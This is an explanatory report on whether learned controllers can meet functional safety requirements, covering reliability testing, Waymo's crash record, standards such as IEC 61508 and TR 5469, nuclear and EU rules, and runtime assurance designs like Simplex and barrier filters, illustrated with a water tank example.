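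The network itself can be far less accurate than that, because the system doesn't depend on a single image. It examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6. To miss the sign, the network has to miss it in 7 or more. If it misses each image with probability 0.1, independently of the others, then:

probability of missing the sign = sum over k from 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00005

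C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The calculation gives one missed sign in 20,000, a quarter of the rate the target allows. The network could miss up to 12.4% of images before the system exceeded the target rate.

Pai assumes that the camera works and stays in place, that nothing else in view looks like a No Entry sign, that the images arrive intact and in order, and that processing before the network adds nothing misleading. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

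### Why independent frames matter

The vote among 12 images works this well only if the misses are independent, which is unlikely for images taken moments apart. A network that misses one frame in ten would miss five in a row one time in 100,000 if the misses were independent. But if low sun or dirt on the lens causes the misses, that cause is still there in the next frame, and the network misses five in a row one time in ten.

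A few persistent causes are enough to spoil the result. In each case below, the network misses 10% of all images.

| Cause of the misses | Signs missed |
|---|---|
| Independent in every image | 1 in 20,000 |
| Glare hides the sign throughout 1 approach in 100; the other misses are independent | 1 in 100 |
| A lasting cause in every case | 1 in 10 |

If glare affects 1 approach in 100, nine tenths of the missed images are still independent, but the system misses 50 times as many signs as it is allowed to. The same calculation applies to redundant channels that share a common cause of failure.

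Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent and argues that the model can still be used to set requirements if engineers verify them with realistic image sequences. That seems reasonable, but it means that testing the network's accuracy on single images isn't enough. Pai calculates that such a test needs about 26,400 independent images. Under the 3/p rule, showing directly that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 takes about 15,000 approaches without a miss. These would have to cover many airports, seasons and times of day, because 15,000 approaches to the same sign in clear weather would mostly repeat one test. An airline with many aircraft could probably collect enough varied approaches.

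### Whether failure rates fit design errors

Fault trees and failure rates come from hardware engineering, where parts break at random. In a 2023 report, Khlaaf argues that they don't suit software or AI, whose failures are systematic. A design error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, until someone changes the design. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and thinks trying to do so does little to uncover the design errors that matter. Aviation guidelines are partly consistent with this view. Pai explains that they apply numerical targets to hardware, while for software they specify how rigorous the development has to be.

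Butler and Finelli had already answered the first point. They agreed that software doesn't wear out and that a program is either correct or incorrect. But its inputs come from an unpredictable world, so its errors still occur at random times. Pai uses the same idea to define a neural network's failure probability as the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. Suppose the tank's camera-based model always misreads the level when there is foam, and foam appears on 1 day in 1,000. The model then fails on 1 day in 1,000, even though it always gives the same output for the same image.

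The failure rate has a clear meaning, but it depends as much on the model's surroundings as on the model. If the plant changes a chemical and foam starts to appear once a week, the failure rate rises about 140-fold, even though the model hasn't changed.

Khlaaf's other point still holds, because nobody can tell from a failure rate of 1 day in 1,000 that foam is the cause. Engineers find that out by studying the conditions in which the tank will operate, which Khlaaf recommends defining explicitly. Littlewood and Strigini report that some experts they respect reject probabilities for design errors altogether. The two reply that even choosing between two development methods depends on which would lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. For the tank, design analysis could reveal the foam problem, and the failure rate would help the owner decide whether to keep the tank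 running until someone fixes it.

### What 271 million robotaxi miles show

Waymo's robotaxis provide an unusually large record of learned software operating in a safety-critical control loop. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas and were adding about 50 million miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The table uses figures from El Español and Waymo, and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

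| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Estimate for human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| With any injury | About 182 | About 1,023 |
| With a serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 |
| Between vehicles at intersections, with injury | 15 | 404 |

Chance can't explain differences this large. With only three serious crashes, the true long-run average over the same distance could be as high as about eight, but even that would be 86% below the human estimate.

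The estimate of human drivers' injury crash rate is less certain than Waymo's count of its own crashes. It starts from police reports and the distances people drive in the same areas. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo then applies a 32% correction for injury crashes not reported to the police. Without the correction, the robotaxis would still have about three quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

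Empty cars also improve Waymo's safety figures, since they carry nobody who could get hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. But the lack of passengers can hardly explain the 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites other critics, who object to comparing new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. If they are right, ordinary cars with better braking might achieve much of the same benefit, but that would not make the robotaxis any less safe.

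An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, supports the overall result. It covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. In Austin, however, the robotaxis crashed 4% more often than human drivers, according to Clubic, so an average over several cities can hide a local problem.

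This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. To show a rate below one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive 300 million miles without one, or about 470 million with one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death in the federal crash reports from September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the crash still belongs in a count that ignores fault.

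The record is also too short to show the higher SILs. At an average of 20 mph, 271 million miles is about 13.6 million hours. Even if the cars had never failed dangerously in that time, the 3/λ rule would show only a rate below one dangerous failure per 4.5 million hours, which is within SIL 2. Showing SIL 3 would take more than twice the distance. Waymo also changes its software, so the miles are spread over successive versions and the newest has a much shorter record.

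A good record on city streets also can't show how the cars will do elsewhere. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal crash data for Phoenix had not revealed this weakness, since they showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction.

Few industrial plants could collect a comparable record. Waymo has about 4,000 cars, and human drivers crash often enough to provide a benchmark. If 4,000 waterworks ran the same learned controller, they would accumulate 30 million hours in about ten months, but their customers would bear the risk during that time. A chemical plant may have the only controller of its kind, and the accident the plant most needs to prevent may never have happened anywhere.

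## The case for deterministic control, and what safety standards require

Testing can show that a simple trip meets a modest reliability target, but testing a complex controller enough to show that it meets a strict target would take far too long. Engineers therefore also try to establish safety by reasoning about a design before it runs. For this reason, many want critical control to be deterministic, which would exclude most learned components. But they use "deterministic" for at least five different properties, and a learned component can have some of them.

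### Five meanings of "deterministic"

The table compares the tank's formula with a frozen neural network, whose weights do not change after training, and with a language model that a company runs on a shared server.

| Property | Meaning | Tank's formula | Frozen network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable output | The same input and internal state give the same output | Yes | Yes | Not always |
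| Specified behaviour | Someone wrote down in advance what it should do for every input | Yes | No | No |
| Bounded response time | It always answers within a known time | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Analysability | Engineers can work out its behaviour without trying every input | Yes | Only partly | Hardly |
| Simplicity | One person can understand all of it | Yes | No | No |

A frozen network's response time is easy to bound because the network does the same amount of arithmetic on every cycle. In the simulated delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues used, the network turns 48 distance readings into two wheel speeds. If it had two hidden layers of 64 units, each cycle would take 48 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 2 = 7,296 multiplications. A slow processor doing a million multiplications per second would finish in about 7 milliseconds, whatever the readings were. With the same hardware and software,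 the same readings would always give the same speeds.

Repeatable output helps engineers investigate an error, because they can reproduce it by feeding in the same readings. But to find out which other readings cause errors, they would have to analyse the network, which is hard even for one this small. In a common design, each unit either passes on its sum or outputs zero, and each combination of active units can give a different formula for the wheel speeds, whereas the tank's controller has only one formula. With 128 units there are up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Far fewer can actually occur, but still far too many for anyone to read through.

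Verification software can prove some statements about small neural networks, for example that a tank controller never sets the inflow above 0.02 m³ per second when the level is over 3 m. The requirement has to be written in numbers, and nobody can do that for a network that recognises foam in camera images, because it would mean listing which combinations of pixels show foam.

A frozen neural network is deterministic, but it lacks a specification and a structure that would let engineers reason about how it might fail. These properties are easy to confuse. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) describes ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, as built on the assumption that the same inputs produce the same outputs. It then states that machine learning breaks this assumption, although a frozen network satisfies it.

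A language model may not even give the same output each time it receives the same input. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring each candidate and usually choosing partly at random among the best. Its operator can turn off the randomness so that the model always takes the highest-scoring token, but the output may still vary because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A shared server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of addition. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can change which one is chosen, and all the text that follows may then be different.

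An agent could therefore choose a setpoint of 2.5 m in one run and 2.6 m in another from identical readings. The server is still strictly deterministic, because other customers' requests are part of its input, but the tank's owner has no record of them and so can't reproduce the result. The owner could make the output repeatable by running the model on site with software that always adds in the same order, though this is usually slower. The model would still have no specification and be far too complex to analyse.

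### The argument and its premises

The case for keeping learned components out of safety functions depends mostly on specification and analysability. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Owners have to show that a critical control function is safe before they rely on it.
2. To show this, they need a specification and behaviour that engineers can analyse.
3. Learned components have neither.
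4. Therefore, learned components should not carry the safety function.

Demanding proof in advance makes sense if a single accident could kill many people, because the owner can't rely on learning from experience. But the demand can also keep a less safe system in use. Suppose workers at a chemical plant watch for leaking vapour and miss 1 leak in 20. A learned camera system detects all of 300 varied trial leaks, which shows with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. If the plant has two dangerous leaks a year, the workers miss one every ten years on average, while the camera would miss at most one every 50 years. An owner who insists on showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a miss, and the workers would go on missing 1 leak in 20 until those trials were finished.

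The nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC accept this kind of reasoning in some cases. Their example is a glove box, a sealed cabinet where workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. If an AI system does the handling instead, the risk that it damages the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers avoid. Waymo's record also supports this reasoning, since its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

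In each of these cases the alternative to AI is a person, but AI should be compared with the best available alternative, which is often a cheap switch. Most trips in a process plant respond to a level, a pressure or a temperature, which a simple device can measure. If a fixed gas detector at the chemical plant missed only 1 leak in 1,000, installing the camera instead would make the plant more dangerous, even though the camera is better than the workers.

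### Whether analysis is necessary

Deterministic software has also contributed to deaths. MCAS, the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, had all five properties in the table but contributed to two crashes. Boeing's analysis failed largely because of an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond, and checking the code would not have exposed it.

The crashes show that analysable software isn't enough for safety. They don't refute the argument for it, which claims only that it is necessary, but its benefit may be smaller than its supporters suggest. Analysability did help afterwards, because once investigators knew what had happened, engineers could read the rules, see that the software relied on one sensor and could act repeatedly, and change those rules with a good idea of the effects. Retraining a neural network on the case that went wrong may also change its behaviour in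 other cases, and engineers can find out only by testing it again.

Statistical testing is a more serious challenge to the premise that engineers need a specification and analysis, because it doesn't require examining the software's internals. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, writes that such methods could in theory cover learned software, but that their use for safety-related software is controversial. Judging by the length of test required, testing alone may be enough for a function that needs SIL 1 or perhaps SIL 2, if the tests resemble real use. For SIL 3 and 4, testing usually takes too long, so the premise is close to correct.

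### Whether learned components lack both

Some learned components are as easy to analyse as handwritten ones. Suppose software estimates the two constants in the tank's formula from a year of records and arrives at:

inflow = 0.0201 + 0.0098 × (3 − measured level)

This controller learned its behaviour from data, yet an engineer can check it in a minute. Engineers can check even a neural network if it has only one input. A sensor that reports whole millimetres from 0 to 5 m has 5,001 possible readings, so they can calculate the output for each one and compare the list with a specification. This soon becomes impossible as inputs are added, because 48 readings with only ten possible values each give 10⁴⁸ combinations.

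ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, draws a similar distinction. If a model follows a known scientific relationship between the main quantities, its developers can show that it meets functional safety requirements. This is hard when the physical process is too complex for a scientific model, which is often why engineers chose AI. Ladkin adds that standard methods can mostly handle older, symbolic AI, which uses explicit logical rules.

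Nobody has found a set of rules that works well for tasks such as vision. A draft amendment to the European railway software standard, in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, describes machine learning as valuable where engineers can't fully specify the requirements with truth tables and logic. The specification is therefore missing because of the task as much as the network. If engineers could write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian, they would have little need to train a model. Ladkin observes that road vehicles use learned vision because of what it can do, even though the methods in IEC 61508 can't handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse.

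Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. A railway can fence its tracks, and the tank's owner can replace the camera with a float. Engineers can't do this for a car on a city street, where the alternative to learned vision is a human driver. The argument for deterministic control is therefore much stronger for a boiler or a reactor than for a car.

Industry overcame earlier doubts about software. Until the 1980s, according to Lundteigen, safety systems used simple electromechanical relays. When PLCs arrived, many engineers objected that software was less transparent, that its faults could stay hidden for years, that people could change it too easily and that there was no accepted way to develop it safely. Industry spent the 1990s working out such methods, and the first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998. PLCs could also do things that relays couldn't, such as report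 their own faults.

This precedent is encouraging, but engineers could already specify what a PLC program should do and read its code, so they mainly needed better discipline and tools. For a neural network that handles vision, they would need a substitute for the specification.

Even if the argument succeeds, a learned component may still handle ordinary control while a separate trip carries out the safety function. But many machines and railway signalling systems have no separate trip, so the control function itself has to meet the safety standard.

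### What IEC 61508 allows

Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still in force, as not permitting AI in safety functions. She gives four reasons, based on qualities that the standard expects of software:

- The training data stand in for a specification, so the specification is vague.
- Engineers can't review a trained model for design faults as they would review code.
- The model isn't simple enough for them to verify it fully.
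- Its behaviour may be unexpected if the training data were incomplete or its performance declines.

All of these reasons would still apply if the model always gave the same output for the same input, so freezing the network would address very little of the objection.

The standard advises against one narrow use of AI but does not ban it. A table in its software part marks AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Engineers may still use it if they justify the choice and the safety assessor agrees. Lundteigen's stronger conclusion follows from the standard's general requirements, which a neural network would struggle to meet at any SIL.

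A third edition is nearly ready and uses three classes of technology from TR 5469. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology, such as the tank formula with learned constants, using existing functional safety standards. Class II technology doesn't fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods to make up the difference. They can't yet identify such methods for Class III.

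According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft first part of the new edition applies to Class I software, and to Class II software with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes Class III software, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it. The new edition would therefore replace a general discouragement of AI with a route to compliance for some kinds. A large vision network would probably struggle to qualify, because someone must first show that adequate methods exist.

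The final vote on the first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's project page, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The separate document may take longer. Its first part sets requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions around AI, and for AI tools that help design safety functions, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body. The third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. If the IEC standard appears first, engineers will be allowed to use a Class II component but will have no finished requirements to follow.

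### TR 5469 and Ladkin's criticism

TR 5469 also sorts AI by how it relates to the safety function. The examples from the tank show how much this matters.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A camera model that closes the second valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model that diagnoses wear in the second valve |
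| B1 and B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system, with or without automated decisions in the resulting function | A program that drafts the trip's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller that sets the inflow |
| D | Outside it, with no effect because of strict separation | A billing forecast |

Most learned controllers in industry are probably at Level C. ISO/IEC give the example of AI that cuts turbine maintenance at a nuclear power station, which could change how often a safety system has to act. If a learned controller let the water reach the tank's trip once a month instead of once in five years, the tank would overflow about once in 17 years instead of once in 1,000, even though the trip contains no AI and works as well as before. A rule that only keeps AI out of the trip would not prevent this increase.

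The report is guidance and contains no mandatory requirements. But Ladkin notes that courts and other organisations treat such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice, so mistakes in the report could matter.

His main objection concerns how TR 5469 divides an AI system into a model, which contains the knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce something like a prediction. The report treats the algorithm as ordinary software that engineers can often check under IEC 61508, because the algorithm contains little knowledge of the system's goals.

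Ladkin tests this division on adaptive flight control. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted the commands to its control surfaces. One aim was to let the pilot fly normally even if the aircraft lost some of those surfaces, for example to battle damage. The network is a main contributor to safety because its output changes what the aircraft does, and it also contains most of the knowledge about how to reach the goal. It is neither a store of facts for another program to consult nor simple supporting software. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 leaves the safety of adaptive controllers unresolved.

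The criticism is strongest for a network that keeps learning in flight. ISO/IEC acknowledge that continued learning moves a system away from the behaviour that engineers tested. For a frozen network, engineers could treat the weights as the model and the multiplication routine as the algorithm, and then check the routine like any other software, but the weights would still be harder to check.

The F-15 also shows why someone might want a learned controller despite these difficulties. Engineers can't write a separate rule for every combination of damaged surfaces. But the aircraft had human pilots and flew over a sparsely populated desert, so a failure would have endangered few people. A water company that tests an adaptive controller on a town's supply would put many more people at risk.

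### Railways and road vehicles

The railway software standard, EN 50716, follows a chain that runs from the requirements for the whole system down to individual pieces of code. At each step, engineers check that the new level of detail matches the one above. The draft amendment in *Railway Applications* explains that machine learning breaks this chain, because nobody can trace a particular requirement to a particular part of a trained network. It lists four problems that neither existing methods nor those under development can yet solve with confidence:

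- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying software whose structure nobody can analyse
- checking that the network has learned the intended function
- dealing with deliberately misleading inputs and with correlations that have no causal basis

Despite this list, the draft describes how machine learning could be used for a function with a SIL. Engineers would have to develop the model's program and the training algorithm under the normal rules, then add new measures for the training process and the trained result, which the draft does not specify. The April 2026 draft adds only guidance, on the grounds that standards for AI are too immature to support less restrictive rules. iTeh Standards lists April 2027 as the planned publication date.

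Carmakers have gone further, probably because they can't do without learned vision. According to Embedded Computing Design, ISO 8800, published in late 2024, adds AI requirements to those of ISO 26262. Developers must define the conditions in which a learned component can operate safely and show that the vehicle stays within them. They must also document the quality and origin of the training data and provide evidence of safe behaviour across a representative range of real conditions. The safety argument therefore relies less on proof and more on testing, which brings back the difficulty of collecting enough independent and varied evidence.

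### Nuclear power

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort AI into four regions by how serious its failure would be and how much time people have to check its output.

| | People can check the output before anyone acts on it | Little or no time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: the most freedom to use AI | Region 2: needs upkeep so that performance doesn't decline |
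| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region 3: for example, a tool for planning maintenance of safety systems | Region 4: for example, AI that optimises control and protection |

The same software can belong in different regions at different plants. The tank's overnight optimiser would be in Region 2 if an overflow only wetted a car park, and in Region 4 if the tank held acid and people worked beneath it.

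The regulators want the simplest technology that will do the job, because it has fewer unknown ways to fail. They distinguish automation, which follows preset rules, from autonomy, which can respond to situations it wasn't programmed for. A reactor protection system that acts when a measurement passes a limit is an example of automation. Autonomy is useful because nobody has to foresee every situation, but this also means there is no complete list of situations to check it against.

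The regulators also wrote in 2024 that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. That claim seems too sweeping for a component like Pai's airport sign detector, which engineers can test on thousands of representative approaches. It is much fairer for a controller meant to handle rare reactor accidents, because there are hardly any real examples to test it on. The regulators do not forbid using AI where a failure would have extreme consequences, but they expect owners to find it very difficult to justify.

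The legal position in the United States is fairly open. In October 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides, which found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. On 1 May 2026, it proposed new rules, Part 57, for very small reactors whose accidents would have limited effects. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains that the proposal allows for remote and autonomous operation and could let one licensed operator oversee several reactors. The NRC asked for comments by 15 June on whether autonomous operation needs more guidance.

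Autonomous operation need not involve AI, since conventional software could do much of it. To qualify under the proposal, a reactor has to limit both its fuel and the radiation dose that people outside the site could receive in an accident, and its design has to provide for removing heat. If these physical limits hold whatever the controller does, the owner has much less to prove about the software. The owner still has to prove that the controller works correctly if the dose calculation assumes it does.

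### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI used in critical infrastructure as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no SIL and doesn't require deterministic behaviour. For critical infrastructure, suppliers can assess their own compliance without an outside body.

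The preamble describes these safety components as protecting infrastructure or people without being necessary for the system to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A camera-based trip on the tank would clearly fit this description. A learned controller that sets the inflow fits less well, because the tank needs a controller to work. The Act's general definition is wider and includes components whose failure endangers people, so it may still cover such a controller.

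The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Language models that help to build safety systems

CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology (OT), which fits the argument for deterministic control. A language model has no complete specification, its response time varies, and its output may differ between runs. For a trip that closes a valve, a float switch is also cheaper and faster than a language model.

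Using a language model to help write the trip's code is different, because the result is an ordinary program with a fixed function. Engineers can read it, compare it with a specification and test it before anyone installs it. If the model produces a different program the next day, the installed one stays the same. The draft railway amendment therefore treats AI tools separately from AI that runs in the finished system. It mentions uses such as generating code, creating test cases and comparing test results with expected ones. For online tools whose models keep changing, it advises engineers to record the version and, where possible, keep a local copy so that they can reproduce the work years later.

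The protection comes from the later checks, and AI can weaken those too. If the same model writes the trip's code and its tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding, much as CrowdStrike's validation software shared the mistaken assumption behind its faulty file. For the tank, an engineer could instead write the tests from the requirement that the valve must close at 4.5 m, before looking at the model's code.

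## Simple checkers that limit what an AI controller can do

Engineers who can't show that a learned controller is safe can instead limit what it can do. In this approach, called runtime assurance, the learned controller runs the plant, but a simple checker blocks or changes any command that could lead to an accident. The safety argument then depends mainly on the checker and on whatever takes over from the learned controller, both of which can be small programs.

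### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in 2001. According to Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, it combines two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they haven't. The fast program may rearrange the items but not change them, and it has to finish before a timer runs out. A checker then confirms that the result is in order. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. With 1,000 items, a simple slow method needs about 500,000 comparisons, while the check needs 999.

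A controller's command is hard to check because often nobody knows what the correct command is. The Simplex architecture therefore checks only whether the plant would still be recoverable after the command. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the plant. A monitor checks its commands and switches control to a simple, verified backup controller while the backup can still prevent an accident.

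*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines admissible and recoverable states. A plant is in an admissible state if it is within all its safety limits. It is in a recoverable state if the backup could also keep it within those limits from then on. For example, if a tank's level must stay below 4.5 m, a level of 4.45 m with the inlet fully open is admissible, but it is not recoverable if the inlet valve takes a minute to close.

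Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Complex software written for the 777 normally controls the aircraft, while a secondary controller uses rules developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that the 747 rules can handle.

### Where the monitor has to switch

Suppose a learned controller sets the tank's inflow, with the original formula as the backup. The monitor should keep the water below 4.5 m so that the trip remains in reserve. With the inlet fully open, the water rises 0.003 m per second. If the valve needs 60 seconds to close, the water could rise another 0.18 m, so the monitor has to switch by 4.32 m. In general:

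switching level = limit − fastest rise × response time − sensor error

| Assumptions | Monitor must switch by |
|---|---|
| The valve takes 60 seconds to close | 4.32 m |
| The sensor may also read 0.1 m too low | 4.22 m |
| The monitor also checks only every 10 seconds | 4.19 m |

These levels are cautious because they are calculated as if the valve let through the full flow until it had closed. If it closed steadily, the water would rise only about 5 cm in that minute.

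After a switch at 4.32 m, the formula sets the inflow to about 0.007 m³ per second and the level falls back towards 3 m. This keeps the tank in service, whereas the trip would shut the inlet and let the tank empty.

Engineers also have to choose when the learned controller gets control back. If the monitor returned control as soon as the level fell below 4.32 m, the learned controller might immediately open the valve again, and the two controllers could keep alternating. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes latched designs, which keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met. If that condition is the level falling to 3.5 m, the backup runs the tank for about 16 minutes. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the robot's learned controller gets control back only once the robot is safe and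 stable.

The monitor can greatly reduce how often the plant depends on its trip. If a learned controller lets the water reach the trip level once a month, a monitor that prevents 99% of those occasions cuts overflows from about one every 17 years to one every 1,700 years, provided the monitor and the trip fail independently.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when the advanced controller changes. This helps if the owner retrains the controller often. Even with a monitor, the researchers still want some evidence that the advanced controller is safe.

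### Trimming a command instead of replacing it

Simplex replaces the learned controller completely, even if its command was only slightly too large. A filter based on a control barrier function trims the command instead. The function sets how quickly the plant may approach a limit, and allows less speed as the distance shrinks. For the tank:

(inflow − 0.02) ÷ 10 ≤ α × (4.5 − level)

The left side is how fast the water rises, and the right side is the remaining distance multiplied by a constant, α. With α = 0.01 per second and a level of 4.3 m, the water may rise at most 0.002 m per second, so the inflow may not exceed 0.04 m³ per second. If the learned controller requests 0.05, the filter sends 0.04 to the valve, but it passes a request for 0.03 unchanged. At 4.5 m the highest permitted inflow equals the outflow, so the water stops rising.

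The table shows what each design sends to the valve if the learned controller keeps requesting the full 0.05 m³ per second.

| Level | Simplex, switching at 4.32 m | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| 4.10 m | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4.30 m | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 4.35 m | 0.0065 | 0.035 |
| 4.45 m | 0.0055 | 0.025 |

For a plant with several actuators, the filter solves a small optimisation problem on every cycle to find the permitted command closest to the requested one. Hobbs and colleagues note that this makes the output change smoothly and avoids the actuator wear caused by repeated switching, but takes more computing power.

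The tank's inequality assumes that the valve carries out each command immediately. A valve that closes steadily over 60 seconds could still keep up, because the limit tightens slowly. But if the valve did nothing for 60 seconds after each command, the water would reach about 4.53 m and set off the trip. Halving α would prevent this, but the filter would then start to limit a fully open inlet at 3.9 m instead of 4.2 m.

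### A shared sensor or computer

If the tank's only level sensor freezes at 2.5 m, the Simplex monitor never switches and the barrier filter never trims a command. So the checker, like a trip, needs its own sensor, preferably of a different kind.

The checker also needs a rule for what to do when its own data look wrong. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Its designers made it stay inactive if a system it relies on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. While Auto GCAS is inactive, the pilot has no automatic protection. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of leaving a system active in such cases, since MCAS kept acting on faulty data.

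The checker and the learned controller may also share a computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An operating system fault that stops the monitor or the backup leaves the plant unprotected. Sha's group planned to build the backup into a chip, where operating system faults can't affect it. A plant owner could get much the same protection by running the checker on a separate PLC.

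### Hazards the checker doesn't cover

The tank's calculations assume that water always leaves at 0.02 m³ per second. If someone closes the outlet, a fully open inlet raises the water by 5 mm per second instead of 3, and a monitor that switches at 4.32 m switches too late. The barrier filter still permits an inflow of 0.02 m³ per second at 4.5 m, so the water keeps rising. Even the backup formula lets in 0.005 m³ per second at that level. Only the trip, which closes the inlet completely, would stop the water from rising.

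Engineers can avoid this problem by designing for the worst case. If the outflow can range from zero to 0.02 m³ per second, the filter must limit the inflow at a level of 4.3 m to 0.02 m³ per second instead of 0.04, and the backup must be able to shut the inlet fully. The tank then fills more slowly near the top, even on the many days when nobody closes the outlet.

A checker's rules may also miss a hazard altogether. A checker that limits only the water level won't prevent pressure surges from a valve that keeps slamming shut. Engineers could add a rule on how often the valve may move, much as the safety layer in Joo and Kim's air-handling experiment limited the time between setpoint changes. But that rule can conflict with the limit on water level. If the valve may move only once every five minutes, the water can rise 90 cm before the monitor is allowed to close the valve.

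Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar conflict for aircraft that must avoid both the ground and forbidden airspace. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may climb away from the ground and into the forbidden airspace. A single checker that considers both limits can find a better manoeuvre, but it takes more time and money to build.

Engineers who use a checker still have to identify the dangerous conditions in advance, but they don't have to predict how the learned controller will go wrong. This is an advantage with a neural network because it is easier to describe an overfull tank than the combinations of readings that might lead the network to overfill it.

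### When the plant can't simply stop

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller here was a person, but the same check could apply to a neural network's commands.

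An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so engineers have to give the backup another safe condition to aim for. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling path for an aircraft, and for a spacecraft an orbit that keeps it clear of its neighbour without using fuel. Even then, the backup can't always act. Auto GCAS, for example, doesn't act if the aircraft is flying too slowly or its angle of attack is already too high for the manoeuvre.

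Some systems have no backup controller that engineers can verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check each plan during operation instead. The system runs a command from the advanced controller only if it comes with a complete plan for reaching safety afterwards and that plan passes the check. If no new plan passes, the system follows the last one that did. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the method is safe under its assumptions. In their simulations, it kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the neural networks flying them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

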